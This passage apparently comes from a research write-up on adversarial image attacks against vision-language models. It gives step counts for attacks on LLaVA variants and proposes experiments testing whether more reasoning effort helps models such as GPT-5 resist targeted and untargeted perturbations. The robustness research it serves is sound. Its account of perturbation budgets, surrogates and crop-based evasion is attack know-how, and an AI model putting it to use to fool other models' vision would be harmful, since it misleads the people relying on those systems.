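| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.7 steps | 7.0 steps | 6.2 steps | 7.4 steps |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 18.8 steps | 27.2 steps | 6.7 steps | 9.2 steps |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | No success in 100 steps | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 steps | 63.2 steps |

These are averages over four images and three questions about each. At a budget of 64, repetition slowed the attack on the most heavily hardened model by about 38 steps and on the other two by less than three. FARE-LLaVA gained more from repetition at a budget of 16, where the altered images were closer to those it was trained on.

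The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the experiment is a poor proxy for a model's reasoning because the repeated sentence contains the correct answer. The model can resist the attack by reading the prompt and ignoring the image. A user who asks what an image shows can't supply that answer in advance.

#### How far this reconciles the results

The InternVL result explains how both sides could be right. Thinking can help when the encoder preserves enough of the original scene, but it has little information to use when the attack has replaced that scene. o1-v still answers correctly more than half the time on the Attack-Bard images, so some of the original must often survive. Most replies from GPT-4o or GPT-5 to M-Attack's images contain very little of the original scene.

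But McDonald and colleagues didn't test targeted images with open descriptions, the setting where thinking made no difference on commercial models. If their hypothesis is right, thinking should help there too when the encoder is hardened. That is plausible, but the results on Attack-Bard don't establish it.

Their results also don't show that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 has an unhardened encoder. Thinking would make little difference if a targeted attack succeeded only on images whose features were clearly closer to the target and failed only on images whose features were clearly closer to the original. Hardening might make fewer attacks succeed without leaving many ambiguous images for thinking to resolve.

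### How to separate thinking from seeing in a closed model

Outsiders can't replace a commercial model's encoder, but they can keep it fixed by testing one dated snapshot. A good experiment would send that snapshot the same images at several levels of reasoning effort, with any image tools switched off at first. If the service processes images the same way at every level, any change in the results would come from the reasoning.

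The experiment should cross two kinds of image with two kinds of question. The attacker would compute an untargeted and a targeted perturbation for each photograph, using the same surrogates and budget. The model would then describe each image in one test and choose a label in another. If *A* is the share of replies that identify the original content, the effect of thinking specific to attacked images is

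[ *A*(altered, high) − *A*(altered, low) ] − [ *A*(unaltered, high) − *A*(unaltered, low) ].

The second bracket removes the improvement that thinking brings on ordinary images. If the result is positive only for images with untargeted perturbations, the type of perturbation explains most of the disagreement. If it is positive whenever the model is given a list of labels, the question put to the model matters more than the type of perturbation.

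The perturbation budget should leave room for the success rate to rise or fall. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% of images against GPT-6 Astra at ε = 8, which would be a better starting point than a rate of 98% or 100% on GPT-5.

A second test would show whether the features still contain the original scene. Researchers could ask the model to choose between the source and the target, such as "a dog or an elephant", and swap the order of the options to cancel any preference for the first. If the model describes an elephant but often picks the dog, the features contain evidence that its description left out. If it picks the elephant nearly every time at every level of reasoning effort, the evidence of the dog was probably lost before reasoning began. Asking the same question about unaltered elephant photographs would show how often the model picks "dog" by mistake.

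A third test could adapt Claude's task from the study by McDonald and colleagues. The model would describe an altered image at low effort, then choose a label at high effort, once from that description alone and once with the image as well. Higher accuracy with the image would mean that the model can recover information from the image's features while it thinks.

The effect of zooming needs a separate test. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) uses a suitable method, running each of six open models with its cropping tools and again with the tools disabled. Researchers could do the same with altered images wherever a company's API lets them turn the tools on and off.

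They could also supply the crops themselves, giving the model the altered image along with an enlarged crop from either that image or the original, covering the same area in both cases. If the original crop corrects the answer and the altered one doesn't, the model can use a crop to correct itself, but the perturbation still works when enlarged. If neither helps, the model is probably ignoring the crop. Repeating the test with smaller and smaller crops would show whether the perturbation stops working once the crops are smaller than those the attacker used.
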